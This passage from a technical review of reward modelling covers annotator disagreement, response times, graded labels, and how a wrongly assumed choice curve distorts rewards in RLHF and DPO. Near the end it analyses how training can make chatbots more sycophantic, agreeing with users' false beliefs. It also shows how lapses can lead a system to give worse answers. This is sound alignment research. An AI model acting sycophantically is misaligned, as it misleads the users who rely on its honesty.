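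Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100 for the PRISM dataset. The method starts from a shared reward model and gives each person a slope, for how much of the scale they use, and an offset, for how generous they are. It then pulls these estimates towards the population average, especially for people whose ratings provide little information about them. The method reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3.

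Most of that gain came from the offsets, which cancel when someone compares two answers. The personal adjustments could not affect the accuracy of predicted choices, which stayed at 68.3%, because stretching a person's scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. PRISM is therefore stronger evidence for differences in people's criteria than for differences in their precision.

### Modelling different tastes

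If there are two kinds of annotator, a mixture model gives each kind its own scores:

P(A over B) = w σ(g₁) + (1 − w) σ(g₂)

Here w is the first group's share of the annotators, and g₁ and g₂ are the two groups' gaps. Expectation-maximisation DPO fits such models by alternating between estimating which group each annotator belongs to and retraining each group's model.

Pairwise votes alone give little information about the groups of annotators who cast them. Suppose two equally large groups compare A with B, and A wins 60% of the pooled vote. Both groups might choose A 60% of the time, for a mean reward gap of 0.41, or one might choose A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, for a mean gap of 2.8. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that with just two such annotators, no algorithm can always recover their mean reward, even from unlimited votes.

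The mean reward may not be the right target. Each annotator's reward gap between two responses is measured in units of that annotator's own noise, so a simple average gives the most weight to the most consistent annotators, who may not be the ones who care most about the difference.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result that identifying the distribution of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses. Stronger assumptions can partly replace such rankings. Yu and colleagues proved that the slopes and leanings in their model are identifiable if each judge compares enough linked pairs and the leanings follow only a few patterns. In a simulation where six judges knew maths and three knew coding, their model recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs. A model with slopes alone recovered it in 35 runs, and pooling recovered it in none.

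A distributional model predicts a mean and a spread for each response instead of a single score. If the distributions are normal and independent, this is Thurstone's Case III, with disagreement between people included in the spread. A response that people either love or hate can then get a wide spread, whereas a single middling score would hide the disagreement. The spread still combines disagreement with noise, and a normal curve describes a sharply divided group badly.

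Other methods use information about each annotator. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional methods. But background may be a poor guide to individuals. Of six characteristics that Raj tested in PRISM, only gender had a clear effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in people's offsets.

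By contrast, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scores annotators by how often they report the estimated true preference. This makes sense if each pair has one true preference, but where tastes differ, annotators in the minority will get lower scores however consistent they are.

### Asking the same person twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what repeated labels can reveal. The idea is to compare how often two different annotators disagree about a pair with how often one annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. The examples above give these rates:

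| Situation | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% |
| Half prefer A by 2, half prefer B by 2 | 50% | 21% |
| Everyone prefers A by 1, with slopes of 0.45 and 2.70 | 35% | 30% |

The first two situations produce the same 50–50 vote, but about 20 repeated judgments would usually be enough to tell them apart. Saravanan and colleagues proved that the difference between the two rates measures the stable part of the disagreement. If annotators can also call a tie, the labels show how many forced choices were made without a preference. Saravanan and colleagues used only synthetic data in their experiments.

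In the third row, everyone agrees that A is better, but the two rates still differ by 5 percentage points because some annotators are more precise than others. To separate precision from taste, a researcher also has to check which response the consistent annotators choose. If nearly all of them choose A, the annotators differ in precision, and if they split between A and B, the annotators differ in taste.

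Repeated comparisons have to be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer. Swapping the order of the responses also helps, since someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise seem to have a stable preference. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) took both precautions when asking people how similar two responses were. Annotators agreed only modestly with one another but were highly consistent with themselves, so much of their disagreement probably reflected stable differences between them. These results are for judgments of similarity, and may not hold for preferences.

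In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 preference comparisons after three days. They favoured the same response 68% of the time, and 59% of the time when their first preference had been slight. If the two judgments were independent and all pairs equally hard, 68% would mean that people pick their usual favourite about 80% of the time. With so few repeats, the true rate of agreement could easily be 10 points above or below 68%, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

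Repeats can also help check whether annotators are paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels to assess one annotator reliably, because most pairs are closely matched. They propose checking annotators against their own earlier answers, which does not penalize unusual tastes. Their model assumes that careful annotators contradict themselves equally often on every pair, but under the logistic curve this happens 37.5% of the time at a gap of one JND (about 1.1 logits) and only 21% at a gap of 2 logits. A fair check would therefore need to compare annotators on equally difficult pairs.

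Few public datasets allow any of this. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that no two people rated the same item in PRISM and that HelpSteer2 omits annotator identities. MultiPref is an exception, with two crowdworker labels and two expert labels for each of 10,461 pairs.

### When the pooled share is what matters

A developer who releases one chatbot to everyone may want to know only what fraction of people prefer each response. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of a reward model as predicting the fraction of users who would choose A over B. On that view, a 50–50 prediction is correct for an evenly divided population, whatever the reason for the division. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise treats each label as a sample from a population's preferences.

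Pooled preferences can be very reproducible. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare chatbot responses containing advertisements, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. The split-half reliability of the preferences was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled and 0.966 when they were not. This is good evidence that another sample of similar annotators would give similar results, but it doesn't show that individual annotators agree, since two random halves of a divided population would be divided in similar proportions.

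Real reward models predict these shares less well when people have reason to disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. One popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 for prompts with several. Training with a larger margin on pairs where simulated annotators agreed raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63.

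Even if the goal is to reproduce shares, one score per response may not be able to do so, because pooling breaks the rule that log-odds add. The fitted scores then depend on which comparisons are in the data. Procaccia and colleagues showed that adding near-copies of some responses can substantially change the rewards learned by standard training, and that giving the near-copies less weight prevents this.

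The alternative to pooling is to learn a reward for each person, which has drawbacks. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets. Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline, and a method that also learned from other users improved on it by up to 6%. But personalisation lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. It also offered little benefit on the one dataset with human labels, a set of summary comparisons, where each of the five annotators already agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time.

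## Can strength ratings or response times show how large a difference is?

When an annotator picks response A over response B, the label records which one they preferred but almost nothing about how much better it is. Response times, or ratings such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", might indicate the size of the difference. In simple perceptual tasks, people answer faster when the difference is larger. On a large dataset of chatbot comparisons, however, response times were no more useful than a random ordering, and strength ratings brought only a small, statistically insignificant gain.

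### Why one label is not enough

Suppose the gap between two responses is either 1 or 3, and either response is equally likely to be the better one. The chance that an annotator picks the first response is then 50% for both gap sizes, so a single choice doesn't make either size more likely. Many choices on the same pair would show which size is right, because annotators pick the better response 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% of the time at a gap of 3. But most datasets have one label per pair, so a reward model can learn the size of a gap only by generalising from other pairs.

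The size of a difference matters when an AI system has to weigh risks. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Knowing the order of the three outcomes isn't enough to choose between the two actions.

### Evidence accumulation

The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how long a choice takes as well as its result. In the model, the judge keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts towards A at a rate equal to the gap g (A's latent score minus B's), while normal random noise pushes it up and down. The judge picks A when the total reaches a boundary at a, and B when it reaches −a, where a is larger for a more cautious judge.

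Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

P(A over B) = σ(2ag)

mean decision time = (a / g) tanh(ag)

The function tanh(x) is (e^x − e^−x) / (e^x + e^−x), which rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows. When the two responses are equal, the mean time is a².

The choice curve is logistic. Flipping any path of the running total that ends at A's boundary upside down gives a path that ends at B's. The original path is e^(2ag) times as likely as the flipped one, however long it took, so the odds of choosing A are also e^(2ag). *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts the boundaries at 1/2 and −1/2, which makes the log-odds equal the gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

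The curve is logistic because the judge stops once there is enough evidence for one response. If the judge always stopped after a fixed time and picked whichever response was ahead, the same noise would produce a normal curve. So the model gives a reason to expect a logistic curve from people who decide once they have enough evidence, and a normal curve from people who work to a deadline.

With the boundaries at 1/2 and −1/2, the formulas give these values:

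| Gap | Better response chosen | Mean decision time compared with an equal pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 91% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 76% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 48% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 33% |

Choices are more useful for measuring small gaps, and response times are more useful for large ones. As the gap grows from 0 to 1.1, the share of correct choices rises by 25 percentage points, but response time falls by only 9%. As it grows from 4 to 6, the share of correct choices changes by less than 2 percentage points, but response time falls by almost a third. Sawarni and colleagues proved that when rewards are a linear function of known features, the error of an estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if the estimate uses only choices, but polynomially if it also uses response times.

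A single response time is still weak evidence of how large a difference is. Even when two responses are equal, about 30% of decisions are faster than the average decision at a gap of 4.

Caution also affects response time. If a judge doubles their caution, a, their accuracy at a gap g of 1.1 rises from 75% to 90%, but they take 3.2 times as long. The longer times alone would suggest a smaller gap, and the higher accuracy alone would suggest a larger one. Repeated judgments can separate caution from gap size because they provide two equations that determine a and g. The log-odds of the choices equal 2ag. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the mean decision time equals g/a.

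### Faster answers about rotated bars

Xing looked for this pattern in an existing perceptual dataset. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the gap at one of seven levels from −3 to 3, so its true size was known.

The pooled choices followed a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 per level, and individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. The mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. These averages roughly fit the drift-diffusion model, in which a slope of 1.14 implies that decisions at the largest gap take 55% as long as decisions between equally good bars. The recorded times fell only to 64%, but they include the time needed to see the bars and press a key. A constant delay of about 0.4 seconds would explain the difference. This calculation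 ignores the variation between people.

Xing also measured how many bits of information each signal carried. (One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. A response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, about 350 times as much as a choice did, but still less than 2% of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally common sizes.

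People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one level of the gap. The longer look may have influenced the choice, or people may have looked longer at the bar they were about to choose.

Xing's suggestion that response times could reveal hidden differences seems doubtful for differences that annotators miss completely. In the drift-diffusion model, an error nobody notices adds nothing to the drift, so annotators answer as slowly and split as evenly as they would on a true tie.

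### Averages over people who disagree

Response times may be more useful for telling an evenly divided group of annotators from an indifferent one. People with strong preferences should answer faster than indifferent people, whichever response they favour.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, used this idea to estimate a population's average gap without knowing who gave which answer. They converted each response time into a weight, positive if the person chose A and negative if they chose B. They proved that the average of these weights equals the true mean gap in expectation, even if each person answers only once. The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary a, but the researchers can estimate its value from the response times.

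They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They wanted to estimate how much the average person cared about the extra money and about the delay. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person separately and averaged the results to get a target. They then hid who had made each choice and measured how closely the direction of each method's estimate matched the target's, where 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, the new method scored about 0.998 and a pooled Bradley-Terry model between 0.993 and 0.994. The improvement is small because the pooled model was already nearly right. In simulations, the pooled model's error stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the new method's error kept falling.

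The weights make the method vulnerable to careless annotators. With the boundaries at 1/2 and −1/2, an answer that takes the average time for an equal pair counts as a gap of 0.3. An answer in half that time counts as a gap of 2, and an answer in a tenth of that time counts as a gap of 18. An annotator who clicks quickly without reading would therefore count as having an extremely strong preference. The assumption of equal caution is also doubtful, and Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time.

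### Why text is harder

In the bar task, the size of the gap changed the mean response time by 0.8 seconds. A typical reader reads about three words in that time. Decision times for chatbot answers presumably vary by more than 0.8 seconds, but reading times vary far more. A long answer takes longer to read whether or not it is much better. Sawarni and colleagues note that the delay before evidence starts to accumulate may depend on the text. They designed a loss in which small errors in the assumed delay have little effect on the estimated rewards. Learning with this loss outperformed learning from choices alone in synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, including one with images.

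Response times also depend on the annotator. A skilled annotator notices more per second and so answers faster at the same gap, while a cautious one answers more slowly. An annotator who stops to answer the phone seems indifferent, and one who clicks quickly out of boredom seems certain. Kaufmann and colleagues also name fatigue and financial incentives as factors, and cite evidence that people sometimes take longer when they value both options highly.

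### Comparing times only within groups

*ResponseRank* reduces these problems by comparing response times only within groups, such as judgments by the same annotator on texts of similar length. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. The method assumes only that faster answers within a group tend to mean larger gaps, so it needs no formula for response times.

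Suppose a group contains two comparisons. Let g₁ be the model's gap in favour of the chosen response in the faster one, and g₂ the same for the slower one. Training maximises

e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1) × e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)

This formula applies Luce's choice axiom twice, first to pick the strongest preference and then the next strongest. The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison with a gap of zero, which is always ranked last. This pushes both gaps above zero, and ranking the faster comparison first pushes g₁ above g₂. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry's.

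Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method in simulations with 50 comparisons, divided into five groups that answered at very different speeds. These are the average accuracies on new comparisons over 100 runs:

| How the simulated people answered | Bradley-Terry, no times | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked in one pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in choices or times | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
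| Bradley-Terry choices, separate noisy times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Ranking response times within groups helped in every case, but ranking all the times together was worse than ignoring them, because it treated slow people as indifferent. Ranking within groups also raised the correlation between learned and true gap sizes, from 0.53 to 0.68 for Bradley-Terry choices but only from 0.50 to 0.56 in the drift-diffusion simulation, where times were noisier.

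They then trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per pair, using one randomly chosen label for each pair. Besides response times, they tried ranking comparisons by the strength the annotator had stated ("slight" or "clear") and by how far all four annotators agreed. RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward models on different data, gave these average scores over 30 runs:

| Signal used to rank comparisons | Score |
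|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6% |

Response times did no better than a random order, and both lowered the score. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several aspects of each response and justify their answers, and the recorded times included this work. For a typical annotator, the rank correlation between time and text length was 0.47, while the correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08. Grouping by length as well as by annotator weakened the correlation with agreement to −0.05, so the times held little information about agreement, and much of it probably came from length. In simulations, the method could use good response times, so its failure on MultiPref is mainly evidence about the times recorded there. A form that timed only the choice might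 give better results.

Using agreement raised the score by 3 points and let the model match Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, while response times can be recorded without extra labelling. Agreement also helped the ranking method more than it helped a simpler one. When Kaufmann and colleagues turned agreement into a target probability for the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

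### Grades as several criteria

Asking annotators to grade their preferences is more direct than timing them. A natural model for such grades extends the tie threshold. The annotator perceives the gap plus noise, and several criteria divide the scale of perceived differences into grades. With logistic noise and one criterion on each side of zero, this is Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

Suppose annotators cannot call a tie, and they say "significantly better" when the perceived difference exceeds 3 in either direction and "slightly better" otherwise. When A is better by g, they say "A is significantly better" with probability σ(g − 3) and "A is slightly better" with probability σ(g) − σ(g − 3).

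| Label | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A is significantly better | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| A is slightly better | 61.2% | 45.3% |
| B is slightly better | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| B is significantly better | 1.8% | 0.2% |

A rater is 4.2 times as likely to answer "A is significantly better" at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 1, but only 1.3 times as likely to pick A in a plain choice between the two responses. The strength rating therefore gives much more information about the size of the gap. Strong labels are also more reliable. At a gap of 1, 87% of "significantly better" labels favour the better response, compared with 71% of "slightly better" labels.

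This assumes that all annotators use the same criteria. An annotator who says "significantly better" whenever the perceived difference exceeds 1 would use that label for A on 50% of pairs with a gap of 1, instead of 12%. Under a model that assumes shared criteria, this would look as if the annotator had seen larger gaps. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by stated strength, they therefore compared each grade only with others from the same annotator. The gain of 0.6 points over Bradley-Terry was not statistically significant. A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different grade, so their grades went unused.

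### Margins, weights and learned thresholds

Developers have mostly used hand-designed methods to include grades in the Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three common ones in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. In each formula, g is the gap in favour of the chosen response.

Margin: −log σ(g − m)

Weight: −w log σ(g)

Soft label: −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

Meta's Llama 2 team tried margins from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". Suppose 75% of annotators choose A, and all annotators give the same grade to whichever response they choose. Without a margin, the best-fitting reward gap between the two responses is 1.1. Margins of 1, 2 and 3 raise it to 1.8, 2.7 and 3.7. The developer's choice of margin can therefore affect the reward gap more than the votes do.

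*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives strong preferences triple weight. This does not change the best-fitting gap for a pair if everyone gives the same grade. But if the 75% who choose A call it much better and the 25% who choose B call it slightly better, the gap doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. Soft labels instead assign a probability to each grade, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. When all the annotators agree on both the response and the grade, these probabilities give gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the developer again sets the size of the gap.

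Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the criteria from the data along with the rewards. One of their losses is the negative log-likelihood of the ordered-threshold model. The other adds a penalty for each criterion that the predicted reward gap falls on the wrong side of, so the loss is larger when a prediction is off by several grades than when it is off by one. Both losses need a limit on the size of the rewards and criteria. Without one, if the model can place every training example in its correct grade, training can keep lowering the loss by making all the rewards and criteria larger, as happens when Bradley-Terry is fitted to unanimous labels.

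These losses performed as well as or better than the hand-set methods on benchmarks of chat, reasoning and safety. They also predicted the grade of new comparisons to within one level about 85% of the time. This result is encouraging, but the test is lenient, because on a scale with few levels a guess near the middle is often within one level of the right answer.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead trains a reward model to predict the probability of each rating on an ordered scale for a single response. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that A's rating is higher. The model can learn from ordinary choices alone, but it can also use labels that call each response good, normal or bad. These labels place a response on an absolute scale, which comparisons can't do.

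Adding the quality labels changed accuracy very little. Average accuracy over four benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 points for the largest. Without RewardBench, which the researchers suspected of overlapping with training data, the gains were 0.3 to 1.0 points. Such benchmarks mostly test whether the better response gets the higher score, so they could miss an improvement in how well the models estimate the size of the gap. Measuring that directly requires responses whose true gaps are known, as in the simulations and the bar task.

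## What does a wrong curve do to the learned reward and the trained system?

A reward model fitted with the wrong link function can rank every response correctly and still get the differences in reward between them wrong. These errors do no harm if developers only use the reward to pick the best of several responses, but they matter when a system is trained on the reward, because training usually gives a large improvement more weight than a small one. For example, if annotators answer at random 10% of the time, a system trained on their labels might give a much worse response 6.6% of the time instead of 1.8%.

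### When the order survives

Suppose the chance that A beats B rises steadily with the gap between them, along the same curve for every pair. The curve could be normal, logistic with lapses, or one with no formula. For a single pair, the logistic fit gives A the higher score whenever A wins more than half the votes, which happens exactly when A is better.

With more responses, the scores have to fit many pairs at once. If every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their total wins. When A is better than B, A beats each of the other responses more often than B does, and A usually beats B. So A has more total wins and gets the higher score, whatever curve produced the votes.

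The logistic fit still ranks the better response higher when some responses come up more often than others, if each comparison draws its two responses independently. Every response then faces the same mix of opponents, and the better one wins a larger share of its votes. Pairs that developers sample at random from a model meet this condition.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved a similar result for IPO, the method that replaces log-odds with choice probabilities. IPO keeps the right order under any such sampling if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as they do in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. The guarantee fails if preferences only have a consistent order, meaning that the better response wins at least half the votes but doesn't necessarily win more against weaker opponents. In some such cases, changing how often each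 response comes up can move the best response to any rank except last.

### When the order breaks

Even when the same curve holds for every pair, the fit can rank items in the wrong order if some pairs are missing from the data. Suppose A, B, C and D have latent scores of 4, 3.5, 1.75 and 0, and annotators guess on 10% of comparisons. They compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The logistic fit puts A 2.65 above D. It also puts B 1.49 above C and C 1.49 above D, so B ends up 2.99 above D and ranks ahead of A. More votes on these three pairs would only make the wrong order look more certain, but equal numbers of votes on all six pairs would correct it.

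Training can also put responses in the wrong order when annotators choose exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, if the model being trained isn't flexible enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio e^−θ to e^θ to 1, so it can make B more likely only by making A less likely.

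At the start θ is 0, each response has a probability of one third, and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, DPO raises θ because B usually wins. With a penalty weight of 1, this makes B's probability 67%, C's 24% and A's 9%. A, the best response, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen to 1.85.

With equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, A's probability rises to 48% and the average reward to 2.17. C is still more likely than B, because this model can't make both A and B more likely than C. B becomes more likely than A once annotators compare B with C more than about 3.65 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

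Gopalan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with an accurate, separate reward model would never lower the average reward, even with such a restricted policy. Their proposed version of DPO, which adds adjustable variables, consistently matched held-out human preferences better than ordinary DPO.

### Picking the best response

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict choice probabilities accurately. It needs only what they call order consistency, which means that it ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. The learned reward can then make some differences between responses too large and others too small, but the response it ranks highest is still the best one.

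Best-of-N sampling, in which a system writes N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, depends only on how the reward ranks the responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed that it multiplies a response's original probability by N times its percentile rank (as a fraction) to the power N − 1. With four responses, the multiplier for a response at the 90th percentile is 5.8 times the multiplier for one at the median, regardless of the gap between their rewards.

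As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison. The classifier's scores can rank responses correctly but space them wrongly, even when annotators' choices follow a logistic curve exactly. If three responses have latent scores of 4, 2 and 0 and each pair is compared equally often, the best response wins 93% of its comparisons, the middle one 50% and the worst 7%. Converting these shares to log-odds puts the best and worst responses 5.2 apart instead of 4.

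They trained reward models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets, six levels of annotation noise and several ways of choosing pairs. They found the classifiers to be an effective alternative to Bradley-Terry. Their mathematical guarantee is less useful because it needs almost noiseless labels. For example, one way to guarantee the right order on 70% of pairs requires annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs, and the model to agree with 99.75% of the labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

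### When spacing matters

If the only limit on the system is a penalty for drifting from its starting policy, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), as in DPO. Here gap is A's reward minus B's, and β is the penalty weight.

Suppose A's true reward is 4 higher than B's, the starting model produces them equally often, and β is 1. Training on the true gap makes the odds of A over B e^4, or about 55 to 1. If the annotators have a 10% lapse rate, a plain logistic fit to their votes gives a gap of 2.65, and training on that gap makes the odds only 14 to 1. These odds match the votes, 93.4% of which favour A. The trained system has in effect learned to reproduce the annotators' lapses, and it gives B 6.6% of the time.

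Lowering the penalty weight would fix this if every gap had shrunk by the same factor. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proved that when developers fix how far a system may drift overall, the best policy depends on the spacing of the rewards but not on their unit. Lapses also change the spacing, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. A lapse rate of 10% shrinks a gap of 2 by 16% and a gap of 4 by 34%. A penalty weight of 0.66 would restore the right odds for the gap of 4, but the odds for the gap of 2 would be 12.6 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1.

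Average reward over prompts also depends on the spacing between rewards. If a change to a chatbot raises the true reward of its answers by 6 on a quarter of prompts and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest, the true average rises by 0.375. With 10% lapses, the logistic fit shrinks the gain to 2.90 and the loss to 1.30, so the estimated average falls by 0.25. A developer using that estimate would reject the change, even though the reward model ranked the old and new answers correctly on every prompt.

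The same error can make a system take too much risk. Suppose a risky action turns out 1 better than a safe one nine times in ten and 12 worse the other time, so it is 0.3 worse on average. A 10% lapse rate caps every directly measured gap at 2.94, so the logistic fit understates the large loss and puts the risky action about 0.5 ahead on average.

Rare excellent responses can affect training as much as rare terrible ones. In a study of sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues show that a few corrections with very high rewards can decide whether training makes a system more or less sycophantic. Suppose every agreeing answer has a latent score of 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with a penalty weight of 1 cuts this to 15%. A penalty weight of 10 raises it slightly, to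 51%, because agreeing answers have the higher average score and a strong penalty makes the average matter most.

If developers estimate each answer's score by comparing it with ordinary corrections, and annotators lapse 10% of the time, the scores of 5 and 1 shrink to 2.82 and 0.89. The answers are still in the right order, but with a penalty weight of 1, the trained system agrees with the user 48% of the time instead of 15%.

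### What each alternative predicts

The table gives the gaps that a plain logistic fit would produce if annotators chose differently from what it assumes. Each row assumes enough votes on a single pair to measure the vote share precisely. The last column again assumes equal starting probabilities and a penalty weight of 1. The tie threshold row assumes that annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model and call half of all equal pairs ties.

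| How annotators choose | Gap of 0.2 becomes | Gap of 4 becomes | Trained system's odds for the gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 0.20 | 4.00 | 55 to 1 |
| Normal curve with the same slope at zero | 0.20 | 5.09 | 163 to 1 |
| Tie threshold, ties dropped | 0.30 | 5.05 | 156 to 1 |
| Tie threshold, ties split evenly | 0.15 | 3.51 | 33 to 1 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 0.18 | 2.65 | 14 to 1 |
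| Logistic, twice the usual noise on this pair | 0.10 | 2.00 | 7 to 1 |
| Logistic, half the usual noise on this pair | 0.40 | 8.00 | 2,981 to 1 |

Which errors matter most depends on the penalty. At a penalty weight of 1, errors in the small gap barely affect the trained system, which gives the better response between 52% and 60% of the time in every row. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the system almost never gives the worse response when the gap is 4, so errors in that gap stop mattering, but errors in the small gap matter a great deal. For the small gap, the system should give the better response 88% of the time, but it does so 82% of the time if developers split ties and 95% if they drop them.

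The gap between the logistic and normal rows comes from a difference of only about one percentage point in the votes. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a reward model has to estimate such extreme shares from similar pairs, and its ordinary errors could easily exceed that difference. Lapses change the share by much more, from 98.2% to 93.4%.

Unequal noise is also the only alternative in the table that can reverse the order when every pair has the same number of votes. In Xing's example with three responses, uneven attention alone made a logistic fit rank the second-best response first.

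### When no set of scores fits

If preferences don't come from latent scores, there is no true gap to recover, and Pukdee and colleagues proved that training then finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. They also showed that suitable scores exist whenever the chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources, such as a good model and a bad one. If the chosen responses are edited versions of the rejected ones, the two are not independent, and Bradley-Terry may fit the data poorly.

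A test of the theory with 16 simulated items distorted a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were typically within 0.10 of the target for the original preferences and within 0.07 for the distorted ones. The predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the distorted ones. More data brought the scores closer to the target but could not remove the error that came from using scores at all. The accurate scores do not show that such distortions are harmless, because the distortion was chosen to leave the target unchanged.

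Even when latent scores exist, a wrong curve makes the closest Bradley-Terry model depend on how often each pair is compared. With three responses spaced 2 apart and a 10% lapse rate again, the logistic fit puts the best response 3.36 above the worst if annotators only compare neighbours, but only 2.65 above if nearly all the votes compare the best with the worst.

Shapira and colleagues constructed a case in which the logistic fit gets the sign of an average gap wrong. Two answers, a and b, agree with the user's false belief, and two others, c and d, correct it. The starting model gives a, b, c and d with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. When agreeing answers meet corrections, they win these shares:

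| Agreeing answer | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| b | 35.6% | 98.0% |

The log-odds in favour of agreeing average +0.316 when weighted by how often the starting model gives each answer. But the best Bradley-Terry fit to all the pairs gives the agreeing answers an average reward 0.066 lower than the corrections. Under a strong penalty, training on the average log-odds would make the system more sycophantic, while training on the fitted rewards would make it less sycophantic.

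The preferences in this example form a cycle: b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. No increasing curve could fit them, so replacing the logistic curve with a normal one would not solve the problem. The fitted sign is also not obviously the worse one. The positive average comes entirely from b's 98% share against d, and with the same weights the agreeing answers get only 48% of the votes.

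Shapira and colleagues also proved that such a reversal can't happen if the average log-odds are large enough compared with the errors in the fitted probabilities. For example, if all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fit is off by an average of two percentage points, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee the right sign.

### Imperfect teachers in simulated robots

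*B-Pref* provided an early test of how much the annotators' way of choosing matters. Its simulated teachers compared short clips of robots in two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm, where the true reward was known. Each teacher had one peculiarity:

- The perfect teacher always chose the clip with the higher reward.
- The random teacher chose according to Bradley-Terry.
- The mistaken teacher reversed 10% of its answers.
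- The tied teacher called clips equal when their rewards were close, which counted as half a vote for each.
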